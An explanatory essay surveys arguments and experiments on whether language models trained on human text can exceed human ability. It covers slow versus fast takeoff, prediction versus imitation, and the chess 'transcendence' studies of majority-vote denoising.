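# Can language models surpass the human intelligence in their training data? Human-level agents and the case for a slow takeoff

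## What is the claim that AI agents will reach human level and then slow down?

Large language models are AI systems that learn by predicting text, nearly all of it written by people. Companies increasingly use them to run agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers disagree about how far such systems can surpass the human writing they learn from. One view is that agents built on language models can become about as capable as people fairly soon, but will then improve more slowly because nobody has any better-than-human writing to train them on. If so, it might take years to get from the first AI of roughly human ability to AI that is far more capable than anyone.

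Seth Herd spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks before turning to AI safety. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that para-human AI looked "quite achievable with language model agents", but that advancing beyond the human intelligence behind the training text "might be much slower". By "para-human" he meant roughly human-level general ability, with strengths and weaknesses that differ from a person's.

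The comment was written in December 2023 or later, because it replies to a post from that month, Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis had argued that findings about language models may not apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. In the discussion, he allowed that extra software might turn a language model into a general intelligence, but he expected this to take a prohibitive amount of computing power. Herd thought it would take a lot, but no more than a large project could supply.

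### From text to agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write more than one token, it picks one, adds it to the text and predicts again. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely. Developers repeat this step across a large share of the internet to produce a base model. A base model will continue the opening of a physics article in the style of a physics article, and it will probably continue a confused forum post with more confusion.

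This procedure rewards the model for predicting what the author wrote, even when the author was wrong. The worry about a limit at human level begins with this.

Base models are awkward to use, so developers train them further. One way is to train the model to predict a smaller set of chosen texts, such as good answers to questions. This is still imitation, but of better examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a problem, a reward scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings or from a verifier, which is a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. A successful attempt can be one that no person has ever written down, so much of the argument about a human-level limit depends on what RL can do.

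A language model by itself only produces text. Developers place it in a scaffold, software that feeds it prompts, stores its results and connects it to tools. *What is scaffolding*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the word for any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. Its example is Voyager, which used GPT-4 to play Minecraft through a programming interface and could make a diamond pickaxe from scratch. A language model agent is a scaffolded model that pursues a goal over many steps.

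### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period between roughly human-level AI and far superhuman AI. In a fast takeoff, it lasts weeks or months, perhaps less. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes this process but argues that it probably wouldn't run away, because improvements get harder to find.

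People in the field call the extreme version of a fast takeoff "foom". *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a sharp takeoff in one place, in which a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI suddenly arrives in an unprepared world. That kind of AI would differ from current language models, so the forecast can be true even if language models improve slowly.

A slow takeoff takes years. Cotton-Barratt's *On the future of language models* (2023), which Herd credited with raising the possibility, described several years of transformative growth as plausible before the strangest changes began. "Slow" is relative and refers to the pace of takeoff, not its start date, so someone can expect human-level AI next year and still expect a slow takeoff from there.

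That is close to the position Herd gradually reached. In late 2023 he commented on Dearnaley's *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023), which argued that making up for the lack of superhuman text would be slow and costly. On 22 December he wrote under Cotton-Barratt's essay that language model agents might progress slowly beyond the level of the humans they learned from, and that he wanted to think about this more.

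He returned to it in 2025, after Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) predicted that no known avenue of progress would be enough to reach AGI. Herd agreed with almost all of its claims about language models but drew a different conclusion. He pointed out that a human genius who couldn't form new memories or stay on task would be almost useless too. He thought the language model was already good enough, but the system still lacked other parts. Once developers supplied them, he expected human-level AGI to follow. Going from genius to something far beyond could still take years, because the system would keep working in a human-like way.

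In a later comment he said a fairly slow takeoff was "increasingly what I expect", whereas in 2023 he had said only that it might happen. His reasons were that imitating people probably brings diminishing returns and that governments that controlled AGI might deliberately slow the pace. As evidence for the first, he cited Ruthenis's argument and his own reply to it. The second is a political forecast and would apply to any kind of AI. His change of view rested more on judgement than on any new measurement.

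### The argument, step by step

Neither of Herd's short comments lays the reasoning out in full. Put together with the longer essays, it runs like this:

1. A model that imitates human writing well enough comes near human ability.
2. Memory, planning and similar components turn that model into a human-level agent.
3. No better-than-human text exists for a model to imitate.
4. Replacing that missing text with something as useful is slow.
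5. So takeoff by this route is slow.

The first four lines are empirical. Anyone can test models against people to see how close imitation brings them to human ability. The line about memory and planning is more of a prediction about engineering. Herd's *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* compares language models to a person with excellent automatic language processing but no goal-directed agency or memory for events. Herd thought fairly obvious additions would supply what was missing. A commenter who replied to him in 2025 was much less sure, writing that recreating the missing brain systems might take two years or two decades, and that the lack of success so far was some evidence of difficulty.

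The argument depends on the claim that a learner cannot do much better than the writers it learns from. This is a substantive claim about learning, and it is stronger than the claim that no better-than-human text exists, which looks like a truism if one counts only what people have written. Some readers reject the stronger claim outright. According to one response to Cotton-Barratt's essay, predicting human text as well as possible would itself require superintelligence.

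The fourth line is important because it is the only one about speed. Human text could limit imitation but delay progress very little if developers had another good source of training signal. Dearnaley conceded part of this in a postscript, where he wrote that in mathematics, and perhaps coding, easy and reliable checking might let developers generate training data that takes models far beyond human ability. He doubted that such checking would extend to enough fields to matter for general intelligence, though he called it a thought-provoking question.

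The conclusion also applies only to language model agents. Herd remarked that years of gradual progress could give some new technique time to overtake them. A slow takeoff of language model agents might then be followed by a fast takeoff of their replacement.

### Whose level is "human level"?

The phrase can confuse readers, and *Simon Möller's Shortform* proposed dropping it because it anchors people to the idea of a system somewhat like a human. That idea is misleading even for existing models. A reply to Herd in the comments on *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* observed that no human is as well-read as even GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, yet language models had trouble with counting and with the letters inside words.

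Anyone who still uses the phrase "human level" has to say which humans they mean. At the level of a typical professional, an AI could do the ordinary work of a competent accountant or programmer. If it matched the best person in each field, it would surpass every individual who has ever lived, because nobody has been the leading virologist, tax lawyer and number theorist at once. Matching humanity working together would be harder still, because scientific communities and large firms use libraries, instruments and the work of earlier generations to solve problems that no member could solve alone.

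Writers who expect a slowdown disagree about where it will happen. Cotton-Barratt expects progress to slow somewhere near peak human performance, and describes language models as emulating humanity's collective intelligence. Dearnaley allows for models noticeably smarter than the smartest person in history before progress slows. He also notes that the training text includes Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, which groups of people produced slowly, through much debate and editing. A large enough base model could learn, by imitation alone, to write such text in a single pass, which no individual can do.

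The choice of level affects what counts as evidence against the argument. An AI that beats the average doctor at diagnosis is compatible with the argument, and one that beats the best doctor is still compatible with Dearnaley's version. An AI that kept solving problems on which a whole research community had worked for decades would be much harder to reconcile with it, at least for that field. The choice also determines when takeoff begins. Progress from the typical professional to the best expert in each field is part of takeoff if we measure from the typical professional, but comes before it if we measure from the best expert.

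### Better thinking, or more of it

Even if the quality of an AI's thinking stalled near human level, its owners could still run it faster or run a million copies. A commenter on *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* asked readers to imagine smart, immortal people who think 10,000 times as fast as we do, copy themselves at will and share everything they learn. They would transform the world even if each of their thoughts were within human reach.

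Dearnaley agreed that cheap, fast AI of human-comparable ability could do so. He questioned whether the transformation must then keep accelerating without limit. He expected both methods to reach limits eventually, because more copies need more resources and the speed of light limits how fast signals can cross a computer. The commenter made the good point that fast enough researchers could, within months and before reaching those limits, discover AI designs that would otherwise lie far in the future. The commenter argued that the shortcomings of language models would no longer matter after that.

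Herd faced the same objection in 2025. Someone asked him why, if AI runs 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, years of progress would not shrink to days or weeks, apart from the time experiments take. He granted that systems would probably keep getting faster and cheaper, but he doubted that current ones think much faster than humans and suggested that they are mainly quicker at putting thoughts into words. Neither he nor the questioner offered a measurement. It is also unclear how far speed can make up for lower-quality thinking, since a problem that takes a brilliant mathematician a year may take an average one a century, or the average one may never be able to solve it.

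Herd thought AI improving slowly around human level "could be a really good scenario" because the outcome would be less certain if people and a dangerous AI were trying to outwit each other, and people might get a warning before they lost. He argued that once an AI is significantly smarter than everyone, people will already have lost control, so how fast it improves after that matters little.

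## Does learning to predict human text limit a model to human ability?

Cotton-Barratt and Dearnaley make the fullest case that a model can't get much better than the writers it imitates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, gives the best-known reply. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are often talking about different models.

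### The case for a limit

Cotton-Barratt starts with an imaginary perfect predictor of human writing, which would know the true distribution, meaning the exact probability of every way a person might continue a given text. To make sense of these probabilities, he imagines collecting writing from our world and from many slightly different ones, including some a little way into the future. He ranks the best learnable model below this predictor. It is the best model that machine learning could produce from existing text, using a network of reasonable size and a huge but finite amount of computing, such as all the world's computers for a year. Real models rank lower still, and he describes them as "inebriated" versions of the best learnable model, with the better ones less drunk.

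He thinks the perfect predictor would exceed human ability. To predict the later pages of a long document, it would need a detailed model of the author. It would probably also contain knowledge about the world that no person has, such as which untested scientific theories are plausible next steps. But nobody can build it, because a model produces each token in one pass through its network, and one pass is too short for a long calculation. He estimates that the perfect predictor would usually give the correct remainder after dividing a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one, while the best learnable model would almost always get it wrong.

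Cotton-Barratt forecasts a slowdown because of how models acquire their abilities. He accepts the common argument that nothing is special about the human level, so an AI improving quickly when it gets there will keep going, but only for abilities that belong to the training process, such as learning a language and probably generalising from patterns. He rejects it for abilities that the model picks up from the text, such as knowing the law or giving strategic advice. A model gives good legal advice because lawyers have written good legal advice, which is why he puts the slowdown near the best human performance. He therefore thought it a mistake to project the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond human ability, though he allowed that scaffolds and further training might take models that far.

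His boundary is not very firm. Part of a lawyer's skill is finding patterns in old cases, and a model that finds them better than lawyers do might give better advice than any it has read.

In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, Dearnaley argues that a base model would never simulate someone with an IQ of 1,000, to the extent that such a number means anything, even if it had enough computing capacity to do so. His reason is that nobody with an IQ above even 200 wrote any of its training text. Extra capacity makes the model's simulations of human writers more accurate, but the writers it simulates are still human. A very large model might portray a person of average intelligence far better than any novelist or actor could, but that person would still be of average intelligence.

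Developers could try to make the model extrapolate to someone smarter than any author. Dearnaley sorts what it would have to get right into orders of difficulty:

- **Zeroth order:** the smarter mind solves the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes.
- **First order:** it has more words and skills, and reliably solves problems that the weaker mind solves only occasionally.
- **Second order:** it sometimes solves problems that the weaker mind had no chance of solving.
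- **Third order:** its new abilities combine with one another and with its old ones in ways that are hard to foresee.
- **Fourth order and higher:** it has grown up among equals, with teachers, colleagues and predecessors as clever as itself.

Extra speed, accuracy and vocabulary are fairly easy to extrapolate, but Dearnaley thinks everything after that gets steadily harder and matters more. He gives the example of Hollywood writers, who have to guess what a genius would do and give their genius characters the same predictable mistakes. From text by people with IQs up to about 160, he guesses that a model could "probably" extrapolate to 180, "maybe" to 200 and "perhaps" to 220, and he allows 240 to be generous. He thinks that to go further, developers would need a new internet's worth of text from these simulated geniuses, at a steeply rising cost.

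Those numbers are guesses, and nobody knows what an IQ of 240 would mean. Dearnaley also assumes that a model's ability comes from portraying some writer. A model might instead learn facts and methods that none of the writers knew, if those helped it predict what they wrote. Whether training leads to this depends on how it scores the model's predictions.

### What training rewards

Most language models learn by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy loss. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, write it out. Let $p_i(x_i)$ be the probability that the model gave, in advance, to the token $x_i$ that turned out to be at position $i$. The loss on a text of $n$ tokens is

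$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(x_i)$$

A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1 on it, and a model that gave it 0.01 loses about 4.6. The units are nats, and one nat is about 1.4 bits. If the text comes from a true distribution $P$ and the model's own distribution is $Q$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

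The entropy $H(P)$ is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra loss caused by differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. Training can reduce only the divergence.

These formulas don't include the author's ability. If a model uses some fact or calculation to predict the next token better, its loss falls, whether or not any human could have done the same.

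Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, based his case on the observation that text records many things its authors could not have predicted. (GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models.) Scientists write the results section after they have seen the results, and reporters write the news after it has happened, but the model has to predict both without having seen them. Writers can also spend days on a passage that the model must predict one quick pass at a time. Predicting a person's mistake is harder than making it, because the model has to represent the person well enough to tell which mistake is coming.

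Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the line "3127 = 53 × 59" picked 53 and 59 and multiplied them, but a model given 3127 has to predict 53. If it has learned only that some two-digit prime comes next, it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all 21 of them, for a loss of about 3.0 nats (treating the number as one token). A model that can factor 3127 can bring that loss to zero. A computer can instantly multiply primes hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. A model that could do so would still get a lower loss. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that a predictor can need more intelligence than the author it predicts. He did not expect GPTs to factor numbers that large.

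The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a version closer to science. Its page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes an AI that has read only texts from before 1601 and must predict each entry in the journal of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars every evening. Brahe never worked out the laws that govern the planets, but an AI that had done so would predict his entries better, so training would strengthen whatever parts of it could work out those laws. The page also cites AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go and then beat the best human players. AlphaGo is weaker support because it also practised against itself.

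The basic point still needs explaining, judging by AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay whose author admits to having been confused about it for a long time. This point refutes the claim that the objective stops rewarding improvement at human level. It leaves open what a model learns from finite data with finite computation per token, and what the model writes when someone asks it to continue human text. Either could keep a model from reaching superhuman ability even if its objective still rewarded improvement.

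### Better than people at prediction

Language models passed people at next-token prediction years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages of web text and guess each token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, from 2020, scored 56% on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, about 1,400 times smaller, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap may be due to the odd way models split text into tokens, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

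Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to pick the most likely one, so the researchers also tried to estimate people's loss. They showed 54 people pairs of candidate tokens and asked how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than a small model, GPT-2-small. This estimate is rougher because some participants found the scoring confusing and people are generally bad at assigning exact probabilities.

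People still wrote far more coherently than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor needs accurate probabilities for all of them. Very broad knowledge also helps with prediction, such as knowing which rare names turn up where. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that this stored knowledge may confound the comparison between people and models, and that a good predictor can still be a poor planner.

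The models in this experiment are now outdated, but the result is a problem for both sides of the debate. They surpassed people at predicting text, so the training objective did not stop them at human level, yet they were not better than people at writing or reasoning. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post suggested that this is because the loss weights every token equally. In the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care whether the model knows the country, but the loss counts that token no more heavily than "capital" after "the". A model can therefore reduce its loss a lot by getting slightly better at ordinary words, and very little by learning to do something remarkable that comes up once in a million pages.

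### What training finds

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested something very close to the prime-number example. They generated 100 million pairs of primes below 100,000 and wrote each pair on a line with its product. They trained one model, of the same design as a medium-sized GPT-2, to predict the lines forwards and another to predict them backwards, so the second saw the product before the factors. The product determines the factors, so a perfect predictor would have had zero loss on them. The backward model's loss on the larger factor was 8.41 nats. The researchers estimated that it had extracted only 0.57 of a possible 8.98 nats from the product, which is less than one bit. Once it had seen the larger factor, its loss on the smaller one was just 0.02 nats, so it had learned something close to division. It had not learned to factor, although that would also have reduced its loss.

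The researchers expect this to persist in bigger models, since a model of reasonable size that could factor large numbers would be an efficient factoring algorithm, which nobody has. They found a much milder effect in ordinary language. A text holds the same information whichever way you read it, so a perfect predictor would have the same loss in both directions. Their medium-sized models' loss was 0.76% higher backwards in English and 2.65% higher in French. They suggest that some relationships are harder to compute in reverse. What a real model learns from its text therefore depends on how much computation it takes to extract it.

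Factoring is an extreme case, though. Kepler did find the laws of planetary motion in Brahe's data, so at least one mind has done what the Mars example requires. But a model could also predict Brahe's journal quite well without finding any law. Astronomers had predicted the planets' positions tolerably well for more than a thousand years with circles moving on circles. In a note to the same page, If Anyone Builds It mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics. On the page itself, it claims only that an AI could surpass its teachers "in principle", and says modern language models look "not quite there yet". A later note adds that AIs have begun to do new mathematics since the page was drafted in early 2025.

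Someone could now try a version of the Brahe experiment by testing whether a model trained on old text can work out anything that scientists discovered later. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. If this model failed the test, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model is small by current standards and the text may not contain enough evidence.

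In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit accepted its main claim, that predicting internet text does not imply a cap at human intelligence, but rejected the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from it. Yudkowsky had written that GPTs train on a harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Kulveit answered that human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and that with unlimited resources, either task would mean understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same comparison between the brain's predictions and a language model's.

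Kulveit thinks the important differences between the systems are their data, how they are built and how much computation they can use. A mind with limited resources has to choose which predictions are worth the effort. Modeling a person closely enough to foresee their random slips would waste those resources. It might well predict their systematic mistakes, and often the way to do that with the least computation is to copy the reasoning that leads to them. So a limited predictor may end up thinking quite like the people it predicts, even though the objective would reward better predictions.

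In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering people who say imitation can't make an AI smarter than the text it imitates. He agreed that it would be false to say the AI's task is harder than the human one when both are done perfectly, and said he hadn't meant that. A later reviewer of the post accused him of retreating from a bold claim to a safe one, and said the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024 because developers had stopped training models on human text alone. Another commenter defended the post as a claim about incentives, saying that the training objective still rewards improvement at human level. Kulveit had never disputed that. His objection holds against the sentence comparing the two tasks, which is not the mathematical claim it appears to be.

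Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, doubted that the difficulty of the task mattered much. He asked readers to imagine rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. To play perfectly you would have to break the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins only a third of the time after training on this game has learned nothing, so you can't infer a program's ability from the difficulty of perfect play.

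Christiano thought it was better to ask whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict people or *via* predicting people. You could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or have it write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story and see what it concludes. If the written reasoning gives better answers, a good part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take. He thought each method was better in some ways. A model that predicted text almost perfectly would have almost no use for the human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before models got that good.

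Cotton-Barratt and Yudkowsky both think a perfect predictor would know more than humanity does. They seem to disagree mainly about how far real models get their abilities by copying ours. Cotton-Barratt expects a slowdown because he thinks they do learn this way. If that is mostly true, better prediction should bring smaller and smaller gains as models run out of human skill to copy. We can't work out from the loss formula how much of a model's ability comes from copying. We have to measure it, and the answer may differ between law, chess and physics.

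### What the model writes

A model could know more than any of the people who wrote its training text and still write like one of them. Yudkowsky compared a good predictor to an actress who knows you so well that she can play you on stage, mistakes included. She needn't be as error-prone as you are. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes a model is only as capable as the writers it imitates, but it also supports Dearnaley's argument, because the model's output still reproduces human mistakes.

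Suppose the AI that predicts Brahe's journal has worked out how the planets move, and it is given the opening of an essay from 1600 on why Mars sometimes appears to travel backwards. The most likely continuation is what an astronomer of 1600 would have written, an explanation using circular motions. If the AI wrote about ellipses instead, it would describe Mars correctly but predict the essay badly, and its loss would go up. Cotton-Barratt sees a similar problem even for his perfect predictor. If a text begins to describe radically new science, it is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from a more advanced world, so the predictor would continue it as fiction.

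Two commenters under Yudkowsky's post argued about whether the right request could get around this limit. One, titotal, imagined training a future GPT on every human game of chess, with all computer games removed. Titotal thought it would become brilliant at predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves but would lose badly to Stockfish, a chess program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that the order of the text matters. If the winner comes before the moves in each record, you can open with a line announcing that White wins, and a good enough predictor might then play better than any human. Titotal conceded that a future GPT might beat the best human player that way, but still thought that learning from human games would limit it in a way that Stockfish isn't limited. Neither of them had tried it. Shlomi's request also has a flaw, because White wins plenty of human games through Black's blunders, so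 the model may just predict weaker play from Black.

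## Can a model that only imitates people outperform them?

Titotal and Shlomi disagreed about a chess experiment neither had run. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a version with players much weaker than Magnus Carlsen. They trained models to predict the moves of people below a certain rating, and some of the models played better than anyone whose games they had learned from, which the researchers call transcendence. A model that only imitates people can therefore outperform them, but the way transcendence works limits by how much.

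### Asking an expert at random

Suppose $k$ experts answer questions, and expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. For each question in the training data, an expert chosen at random supplies the answer. The answers then follow the average of the experts' distributions:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A reward scores each answer, and $R(f)$ is the average reward that $f$ earns on a set of test questions. A model $\hat f$ trained on these answers transcends its experts if

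$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The model has to beat the best expert, so beating the average one isn't enough.

With unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, the model with the lowest cross-entropy loss is $\bar f$ itself. Its reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best of them:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

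Sampling from this model amounts to picking an expert at random and asking them. If one expert gets 60% of the questions right and another gets 80%, the model gets 70%.

The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. It also assumes that the model samples from exactly the probabilities it has learned, but developers often set it to sample differently.

### Lowering the temperature

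A setting called temperature changes how a model picks among its possible answers. At temperature $\tau$, an answer with probability $p(y)$ gets the new probability

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At temperature 1, nothing changes. Below 1, likely answers become likelier and unlikely ones rarer, and near zero the model always gives its most probable answer. (Zhang and colleagues print a slightly different formula, but it behaves the same way near zero, which is all their proofs need.)

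Suppose two chess players face the same position, and each plays the best move half the time. Otherwise, one plays a move that loses a knight and the other plays a move that loses a rook. A model that imitates both equally gives the best move a probability of 50% and each blunder 25%. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities to get 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, then rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the best move's probability to 67%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays the best move, although each player finds it only half the time.

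Now suppose both players tend to make the same mistake. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and loses the knight 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes this model worse:

| Temperature | Best move, if the players make different mistakes | Best move, if they make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

So a low temperature works like a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best expert at every low enough temperature if and only if it would beat that expert by always giving its most probable answer. The model meets this condition, for example, if each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random elsewhere. It also meets the condition if it learned from a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, so a model could in principle beat the only expert it learned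 from by avoiding that expert's random errors.

In a blog post also called *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and Malach compare the model to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium full of weak players. On every turn, the audience shouts suggestions and the beginner plays the loudest one. Each audience member blunders now and then, but it is rare for most of them to blunder at once.

### The chess experiment

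Zhang and colleagues drew on about a billion games that people played on the chess website Lichess in 2023. They trained three models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and received games only as lines of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

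At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the researchers report about 1450 for the 1000 model. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it. According to Zhang and Malach, the average player is rated around 1500, so the models that exceeded their caps went from weak to average play.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the 1000 model's chance of winning after each move it made, and after moves it might have made at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance by only 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to 39.95%, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 points. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time, up from 23%. These results are what you would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose games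 through occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed to improve on its sources because its training games were not varied enough. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variation in the datasets with higher rating caps. They think a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. If so, the difference between 1500- and 2000-rated players is mostly understanding, which a vote among 1500-rated players won't supply.

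This explanation is plausible but rests on three models. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the measurement leaves out much of the middle of the game. All three models also ended up near a rating of 1500, which might be the limit for a network of this size that can't see the board. Maia 1, the earlier chess model that inspired the experiment, is slight evidence against that. It uses a different kind of network and learned from players rated 1100 to 1200, but it also plays at about 1500.

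Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it isn't evidence of transcendence in language, because the researchers didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

On Shlomi's idea of asking the model for a winning game, the researchers point to Decision Transformer, an earlier system that learned from recorded attempts at a task and their scores. When asked for a higher score, it could beat the best attempt in its data. The researchers call this a promising direction for future work.

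### When the crowd is wrong together

The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* made the crowd argument before the chess paper did. Its example was Francis Galton's story of a 1906 fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The post concluded that a language model can be at most as wise as the crowd, which is wiser than its individual members. One commenter replied that this works only if people's errors are mostly random noise, and that it was unclear why shared bias couldn't account for most of the error.

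Even a little shared error matters a lot. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth when its members' votes have a correlation of $\gamma$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones, and adding more barely helps. If most voters tend to get a certain kind of question wrong, the majority will also get it wrong, however many people vote.

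Researchers have measured this most directly in votes among language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found a similar result in forecasting, where one model alone was more accurate than its group.

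Repeated voting doesn't solve the problem. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses a model that trains on its own majority answer to a single question. If the model initially gives a particular wrong answer at least 75% of the time and samples 32 answers per round, it has at least a 98% chance of still preferring that answer after ten rounds. The result covers only a model that adapts to one question. Training on many questions at once can still improve the model, because what it learns from one may help with another.

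Models share much of their training text, so their mistakes are probably more alike than those of the people who wrote it. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes, which parallels the chess result. If the same is true of human experts, voting will help least in fields where the sources are already good.

It also means that accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful an expert is as a teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a teacher's usefulness depends on how much of their error remains after the student has learned from them. Their proof covers only linear models, which are much simpler than language models, but the chess example works the same way. If two players blunder equally often, the one who blunders at random is more useful to a model than the one who always falls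 for the same trap.

### Other ways to beat the experts

Some of the same researchers later looked for ways a model could outperform experts without relying on a vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of scattered mistakes *skill denoising* and adds two other mechanisms. In *skill selection*, a model answers legal questions as a lawyer would and questions about codes as a cryptographer would. In *skill generalization*, it combines what the lawyer and the cryptographer know to answer a question that neither could answer alone.

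The proof about asking an expert at random does not apply to skill selection, because lawyers write more about law than other people do. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each get 90% of questions right in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about everything, a model that imitates them at temperature 1 also scores 60%. But if each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, still at temperature 1.

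To test all three, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts. Since everything was made up, the models couldn't have learned any of it before. They then simulated experts who each believed some true claims and some false ones, and wrote short paragraphs with sentences like "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest in their own random way. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 such experts got over 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20% at temperature 1. Choosing the most probable answer works like taking a vote among the experts. For any given fact, about 20 of them agree on the truth, while the other 80 scatter their votes over many false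 answers. Real misconceptions are usually less scattered.

In the test of selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, clustered in a few subjects. With enough experts, the model became almost perfect if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. It did worse the more they wrote about other subjects. On the real internet, the people who write most about a subject don't always know it best.

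Generalization was much harder. The researchers asked questions that take two steps, such as which award a film's screenwriter received, where one expert knew the screenwriter and another knew the award. The experts made no mistakes in this part of the study. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and gave it up to 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert did know. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that required combining two experts' knowledge. Always giving the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised the model's score to 37%.

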